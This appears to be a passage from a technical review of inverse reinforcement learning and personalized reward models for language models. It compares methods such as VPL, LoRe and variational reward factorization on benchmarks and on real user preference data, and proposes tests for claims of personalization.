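An anchor action makes the analyst's assumption explicit, whereas the equivalent assumption in IRL is often hidden in the algorithm. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods make the probability of an action proportional to $e^{r(s,a)}$, which implicitly treats demonstrators as short-sighted. For Ana, such a method would return the log-probability reward and represent her as disliking short answers.

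Adversarial IRL, a popular method for large problems, is meant to separate the reward from its shaping. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrators' actions from those of a simulated policy, while training the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. The classifier's score has the form $g + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ is intended to capture the reward and $h$ to absorb the shaping. Kang shows that, even after perfect training, the score equals only the logarithm of the demonstrators' choice probabilities. Recovering the reward from it requires further conditions, including predictable transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. In the example, requiring a state-only reward would force the model to explain Ana's choices entirely by a penalty of 0.75 for returning. The model would then predict that she picks short answers 50% of the time after the full update.

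Adversarial IRL can still work well when its assumptions are roughly right. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. A robot trained by an earlier adversarial method failed completely, but one using the reward from adversarial IRL learned a new way to crawl.

Econometric studies usually report standard errors, but often for rewards with only a few parameters. These standard errors can be misleading if the assumed form of the reward is wrong. Flexible IRL methods avoid rigid forms but generally offer no valid confidence intervals. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate the choice and transition probabilities with machine learning and still derive confidence intervals for quantities such as the difference in value between two policies. The intervals account for limited data, but not for a wrong anchor or an unexpected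 change in the environment. They also describe averages over many observed sequences, so an assistant can't use them to judge how uncertain it should be about one user with ten choices.

IRL researchers often test a model by predicting held-out behaviour or by measuring how well a machine performs with the learned reward. In an early study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, maximum-entropy IRL correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes. Such a test can't distinguish Ana from Ben if the held-out choices come from the same environment as the training choices. Econometricians can sometimes run a stronger test. They fit the model to the control group of a field experiment, then check whether it predicts how the treated group responded. Rawat and Rust cite two studies whose models passed this test.

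*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) combines IRL with econometrics. It studies people who read fiction in instalments and decide after each episode whether to continue. They may have to pay or wait for the next episode, and they weigh this against how much they expect to enjoy the rest of the story. The model extends adversarial IRL to allow for rewards that depend on actions and for unobserved differences between readers. Rawat and Rust explain that it uses neural networks to account for the text itself and takes its anchor from econometrics by setting a reader's reward to zero from the point where they stop.

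Lee and colleagues used the estimated rewards to compare ways of charging for episodes. They found that free access can help readers who are willing to pay a lot get through weaker episodes, and that these readers may then buy more later. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free would therefore raise revenue. A model that treated each episode as a separate choice would not capture this effect, because the effect depends on what readers expect later in the story.

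The experimental test supports the model's predictions about how groups of readers respond, but it doesn't establish what any one reader values. Someone with a shelf of other novels gives up less by stopping than someone with nothing else to read. If the model sets the value of stopping to zero for both, its estimates may show the first reader as having a weaker taste for the story. Allowing for unobserved differences between readers doesn't solve this, since the model still has to attribute those differences to something. The model also assumes readers have accurate expectations about later episodes. A reader who wrongly expects the story to get worse will stop early, just like one who doesn't enjoy it.

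## Do personalized reward models recover individual preferences in language-model data?

Personalized reward models apply these methods to the assistant's original problem, in which people choose between answers written in ordinary language. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers, which takes the place of a short list of attributes such as brevity and coverage. The developer then has to learn which combinations of these numbers matter to people and how much each combination matters to each user.

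Several methods predict simulated users' choices well. On real people's choices, most reported gains are small, and it is hard to tell how much of them comes from fitting the individual. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test, found no reliable benefit from fitting anything to individual users.

### The main designs as choice models

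Many of these models give user $u$ the reward function

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^K w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and the $\phi_k$ are reward functions that all users share. The shared rewards act as attributes and the weights $w_{uk}$ as taste coefficients. If $\phi_1$ measured brevity and $\phi_2$ measured coverage, this would be the model from the original example. The table compares the main designs with the choice models they resemble.

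| Method | What differs between users | Closest choice model | What it keeps for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL (2024) | A latent vector inferred by a network | Mixed logit with flexible utility | An approximate posterior |
| LoRe (2025) | Non-negative weights that sum to one | A separate logit for each user, with learned attributes | A point estimate |
| PReF (2025) | Weights, with a penalty on large values | A penalized logit for each user | A point estimate |
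| Variational reward factorization (2026) | A normal distribution over tastes | Mixed logit, in part | A distribution, reduced to a point estimate |
| In-context adaptation (2026) | Earlier choices in the model's input | Prediction from a posterior | Usually only a prediction |

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) criticize LoRe and PReF for estimating each user's weights in isolation. Both methods use the same attributes for all users but no population distribution of tastes, so nothing pulls an uncertain estimate toward what most people like.

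VPL (variational preference learning) comes closest to a proper individual posterior. One network reads a user's choices $c$ and returns a normal distribution $q(z \mid c)$ over a latent vector $z$, which stands for the user's tastes. Another network scores answers given $z$. Methods of this kind are trained to maximize

$$E_{q}\big[\ln P(c \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid c)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

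where the second term measures how far $q$ is from the population distribution $p$. If $q$ could take any shape, the maximum would be exactly the individual posterior. But training can also settle on a solution where $q$ is the same for everyone and the model ignores $z$. Lee and colleagues report that this happens to VPL when users give little feedback. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested VPL on a set of simulated users called UF-P-2, and it predicted 50% of choices, no better than chance.

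Variational reward factorization, Lee and colleagues' method, turns each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution over tastes and multiplies these distributions. The result narrows as the user makes more choices, like a posterior. The method then measures this distribution's distance from each of $K$ typical taste distributions and converts the distances into a single set of weights. But if the typical distributions all have the same width, the width of the user's distribution cancels out of the weights. A user with one comparison would then get the same weights as a user with a hundred, if their distributions had the same mean.

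The training formula allows for uncertainty, but it uses the same weights to describe both mixed tastes and uncertainty about tastes. Suppose one shared reward scores answer A 3 higher than answer B, another scores B 1 higher than A, and the user has a weight of one half on each reward. If the user values both rewards equally, the utility difference is 1 and they pick A 73% of the time. If they follow only one of the rewards and we don't know which, the chance that they pick A is 61%. The formula gives 65% in both cases because the weights are the same.

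### Learning from choices in context

An in-context model reads a user's earlier comparisons along with the new pair of answers. Developers train it across many users to predict each user's next choice. On a logarithmic score, the best predictions average over the individual posterior. So a network could, in principle, learn to predict like a mixed logit without calculating any taste coefficients.

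Wang and colleagues tested whether such networks use the choices. They reversed the labels on a simulated user's earlier comparisons, so that these examples described someone with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The examples raised accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from about 49% to at least 97%, so the networks weren't ignoring them, but accuracy on new data reached only 52–53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on shortcuts, such as what the user had asked about, instead of which answers the user preferred.

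Their alternative adjusts some of the network's weights for each user, in proportion to the sum of the chosen answers' features minus the rejected answers' features. Reversing every label therefore reverses the adjustment exactly. In tests, reversing the labels changed 78% of initially correct predictions. The method also raised accuracy on UF-P-2 to about 75%. The adjustment is still a point estimate, with no measure of uncertainty.

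Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simple network that uses almost the same quantity, the average difference between chosen and rejected features. Suppose every pair of answers differs only in length, by 300 words. For a user with brevity coefficient $\beta$, the average difference approaches $3\tanh(1.5\beta)$ as the user makes more choices. This limit levels off as $\beta$ grows, but the network estimates $\beta$ by multiplying the average difference by a fixed number. If that number gives the right estimate for a user with a coefficient of 0.5, the estimate for a user with a coefficient of 2 will approach 0.78 as that user makes more choices.

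Sun and colleagues prove only that this one-layer network can fail to adapt to unseen people from binary choices alone, though they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible. Choices can identify a person's coefficients, as the logit formula showed earlier, so the limitation lies in how the network uses the choices.

One proposal is to add response times, which help to show how strong a preference is. In data on 42 people's food choices, this raised accuracy for people outside the training group from 63% to 71% when the model was given 16 examples. But the supporting theory averages the answers and response times of many people with identical tastes, which an assistant with one user can't do.

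### Simulated users have simple tastes

PersonalLLM, a common benchmark, contains 9,402 prompts with eight answers each, and ten existing reward models have scored every answer. Lee and colleagues explain that a simulated user is a random set of ten non-negative weights, one per reward model, that sum to one. Their version pairs the answer that has the highest weighted score with the one that has the lowest, and the user always prefers the higher-scoring answer. Users' tastes therefore differ along at most nine dimensions, and users make no random errors and don't change from day to day.

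In the setting with the most diverse users, almost all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten reward models. The population therefore consists of roughly ten types, which a model with a few shared rewards can represent well. Identifying a user's type takes only about 3.3 bits of information, and a new user's nine comparisons could carry up to nine bits. Variational reward factorization predicted 95% of choices overall in this setting, compared with 90% for one Bradley–Terry model fitted to everybody and 89% for LoRe.

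The possible gain from personalization can differ between versions of the same benchmark. On Wang and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM, a shared model scored only 49–50%. They also used different language models, but the lower score probably comes mostly from how they chose the pairs of answers. If all ten reward models agree on which answer is better, a shared model can predict the choice without knowing the user.

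In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to make personal preference the only difference between answers. Using real users' questions and lists of what each user wanted from an answer, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those wishes and another that avoided them. The best reward model chose the intended answer up to 76% of the time without seeing information about the user, which suggests the answers also differed in general quality. Human raters gave the answers that avoided the user's wishes average helpfulness scores of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the intended answers. The best-scoring model was also Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers.

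When both were trained on this benchmark, VPL beat a shared Bradley–Terry model by about six and ten percentage points in two of three subject areas and trailed it by one point in the third. But the benchmark can't test whether a model has learned a user's lasting preferences, because the labels aren't the users' own choices and each user has only one question.

### A direct test on real people

Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a population part $\bar w$ and a personal part $\delta_u$. If $V$ is a matrix that converts weights into a direction in the embedding, and $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's embedding minus the other's, the model predicts the user's choice with probability

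$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\Delta^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)\big)}.$$

Penalties on the sizes of $V\bar w$ and $V\delta_u$ keep the estimates from growing too large. The second penalty shrinks users toward the population, much like Evgeniou and colleagues' convex method for surveys. Each user gets only a point estimate, but setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows exactly what the personal part contributes.

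They applied the method to two datasets of real people's judgments. PRISM covers people in 75 countries, and its prompts often involve values. The main PRISM analysis included 1,029 people, with a median of 15 comparisons per person in the test data. Community Alignment has 15,000 participants in five countries, from whom they sampled 200 English-language users with at least 50 comparisons each and a median of 225.

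On Community Alignment, the fitted model predicted about 67% of new choices, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. All of the improvement came from the part of the model shared across users. Adding the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. Neither removing the penalty on those terms nor restricting the analysis to users with at least 200 or 250 comparisons made a clear difference.

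Adapting the model to new users didn't help either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared parts to 140 users, then estimated only $\delta_u$ for each of the other 60.

| Comparisons from the new user | Population only | With personal terms | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
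| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The drop after five comparisons is within the variation between the three runs, so it isn't good evidence that adaptation does harm, but there is also no sign that it helps.

A null result could also mean that the method can't find individual tastes. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known and often conflicting tastes. In one test, a single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of their choices, while each user's own fitted direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this difference was about zero.

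They also planted a preference in the PRISM embeddings. They removed any existing preference along a chosen direction, then gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to 83% with it. The method can therefore find a strong preference that divides people into two groups, even with as little data as PRISM provides. The test doesn't show whether it could find weaker or more complicated differences.

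The shared part is also easier to use for prediction than to interpret. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model separately to two halves of a larger Community Alignment sample, the two population directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical directions. But their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and the direction fitted to the first half predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the direction fitted to the second half.

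Identifying what a direction represents is even harder. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write contrasting examples of concepts such as fluency, then used the examples to look for each concept's direction in the embedding. When a different model wrote the examples, the direction for "repetition" partly reversed.

### Why might the personal terms add nothing?

One explanation is that people's lasting tastes differ little in these data. People sometimes change their answers when asked again, which makes small differences harder to find. But personalization can also improve accuracy very little even when people's tastes do differ. Suppose brevity coefficients have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and two answers cover the same points but differ by 300 words. A population model predicts that everyone will pick the shorter one. Knowing every user's coefficient exactly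 would change that prediction for only the 5% who dislike brevity and raise accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

If the shorter answer also loses five points of coverage, and everyone has a coverage coefficient of 0.3, the average user is indifferent. A population model then does no better than chance, while knowing each user's coefficient would give an accuracy of about 66%. The differences between the same users show up only in this second kind of pair. A dataset in which most pairs have an answer that nearly everyone prefers could therefore show no gain from personalization, even if tastes vary a lot.

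The Arena estimates described earlier suggest that tastes for length vary, but that only 9% of users prefer shorter answers. In Community Alignment, word count alone predicted 50.8% of choices. Users may have been indifferent to length, or preferences for long and short answers may have cancelled out. The failure to find useful personal terms is evidence against an even split between users with strong opposing preferences, provided the embeddings record length in a form the model can use.

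Too little data could plausibly explain the lack of gain on PRISM, where a model may have to identify many tastes at once from 15 comparisons. This explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where even users with over 200 comparisons showed no gain. Better-chosen comparisons might still help.

A user's tastes may also depend on the question. Suppose someone likes short answers to factual questions and equally dislikes them when asking for advice. If they ask both kinds equally often, their average taste for brevity is zero, and a single coefficient misses both preferences. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, allow for this with

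$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y'))}},$$

which is a latent class logit whose class probabilities $\pi_k$ depend on the prompt. If everyone's tastes change with the prompt in the same way, this model needs no personal terms. If people differ in how their tastes change, the assistant has to learn several coefficients per user from the same few choices. The first stage of MiCRo doesn't link choices made by the same person, so by itself it can't separate the two possibilities. Its second stage can adapt to information about the user, such as instructions or past interactions.

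Finally, the embeddings may leave out the differences that matter. Eldagla and colleagues used fixed embeddings from a reward model trained to produce one score for everybody, and that training didn't particularly encourage keeping information about minority tastes. Their planted signals can't rule this out, because the researchers defined both the artificial users' tastes and the PRISM signal as directions in the embedding. A stricter test would define the planted preference by a feature of the text. For example, researchers could relabel some users' choices so that those users always pick the answer with fewer examples, then check whether the model finds the pattern.

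The results don't establish which explanation is right. For Community Alignment, modest differences between people that rarely change which answer a person prefers seem a more likely explanation than a simple shortage of data. Tastes that depend on the prompt could produce the same result.

### Gains reported on real people

LoRe's original results on real data seemed much stronger, but Eldagla and colleagues found an error in its published code. The code stored the chosen answer as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to every rejected answer. A model could predict almost every choice by detecting this punctuation. After they fixed the formatting, accuracy on held-out data fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the error had affected their published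 figures.

Two papers from 2026 report more modest gains. Lee and colleagues used PRISM and TL;DR, a set of judgments about summaries of Reddit posts. *PerSPL*, by Xu, Wei and colleagues, used TL;DR and votes from Chatbot Arena. The table compares their personalized models with a single Bradley–Terry model for everybody. In cells with two numbers, the first is for users in the training data and the second is for new users.

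| Data | People | Comparisons per person | Shared model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 1,246 | about 9 | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| TL;DR, Lee and colleagues | 40 | 150 / 50 | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| TL;DR, Xu and colleagues | 40 | 100 / 50 | 63.2% / 64.3% | 70.7% / 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues | 38 | 25 / 12 | 80.3% / 78.1% | 83.0% / 81.0% |

Lee and colleagues' gain on PRISM may not come from knowing the user. When they trained the personalized design with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the shared model. The gain therefore depended on their own training formula, which makes predictions less confident when the shared rewards disagree. Overconfidence was a serious problem for the shared model, whose average logarithmic loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from assigning every choice a probability of 50%.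 A shared model with a better remedy for overconfidence might have closed some of the gap.

Xu and colleagues had the largest gain in the table, seven percentage points on TL;DR. Their method also learns from a large pool of unlabeled answers, but a version trained only on labeled comparisons still scored 69.5% for users in the training data. MRM, another personalized method, reached 70.0%.

But the shared model was a weak baseline. Its results varied widely between runs, and for users in the training data it did slightly worse than the pretrained reward model, which scored 64.5% without any training on TL;DR. LoRe uses the same formula for rewards as Xu and colleagues' method, yet scored only 65.3%, so differences in training can change accuracy by about four points. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues' model also beat LoRe by six points, and none of that gain came from its personal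 terms.

The Arena result comes from 571 test comparisons by 38 active users, so a gain of nearly three percentage points is about 16 comparisons. LoRe, which used only the labeled comparisons, beat the shared model by 1.0 and 0.3 points. Xu and colleagues give confidence intervals that favour their method overall, but they calculated these by resampling the five training runs, so the intervals don't measure how much the result would change with a different group of users.

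*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 TL;DR annotators into two groups and fitted a reward model to each. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model. These differences are tiny and reported without error bars, and all three models are close to chance.

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained small models to pick the candidate text closest to what a particular user had written. These models beat much larger general reward models on all nine datasets. A person's history helps to predict their writing, but a model that matches someone's wording or subject matter may not predict which answer they would choose.

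### What a claim of personalization should show

Three tests would make these results easier to interpret.

**A user's own parameters should predict their choices better than another user's parameters do.** If they don't, the parameters contain no useful information about the individual. For models without separate parameters for each user, a similar check is to reverse the labels on a user's past choices, as Wang and colleagues did.

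The full model should outperform its population-only version. Both versions should use the same embeddings, training method and tuning, as in Eldagla and colleagues' comparison. A separately trained Bradley–Terry model may perform worse for reasons unrelated to personalization.

A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose tastes have variance $\sigma^2$ and an estimate from one user's choices alone has error variance $s^2$. The average squared error for a user is $s^2$ with the estimate from their own choices, $2\sigma^2 + s^2$ with another user's estimate, and $\sigma^2$ with the population mean. In the earlier example with ten choices, these are about 0.42, 0.60 and 0.09. The estimate from the user's own choices contains information about their tastes, but the assistant would do better to use the population mean.

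The method should recover planted preferences of a realistic size. The test should use the same number of comparisons per user as the real data, and at least some of the planted preferences should be rules about the text. The researchers can then estimate the smallest difference between users that the method would have found, which makes a null result much more informative.

All three tests should use new prompts, and the error bars should reflect differences between users as well as between training runs. A logarithmic score would also help, because it can detect differences in preference strength even when they don't change which answer is more likely to be chosen.

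A model that passes these tests can predict individuals but might still not identify their tastes. In further simulations, Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each artificial user's fitted direction was closer to that user's true direction than to any other user's. Their method did much better than chance but still matched about half of the users to the wrong user.
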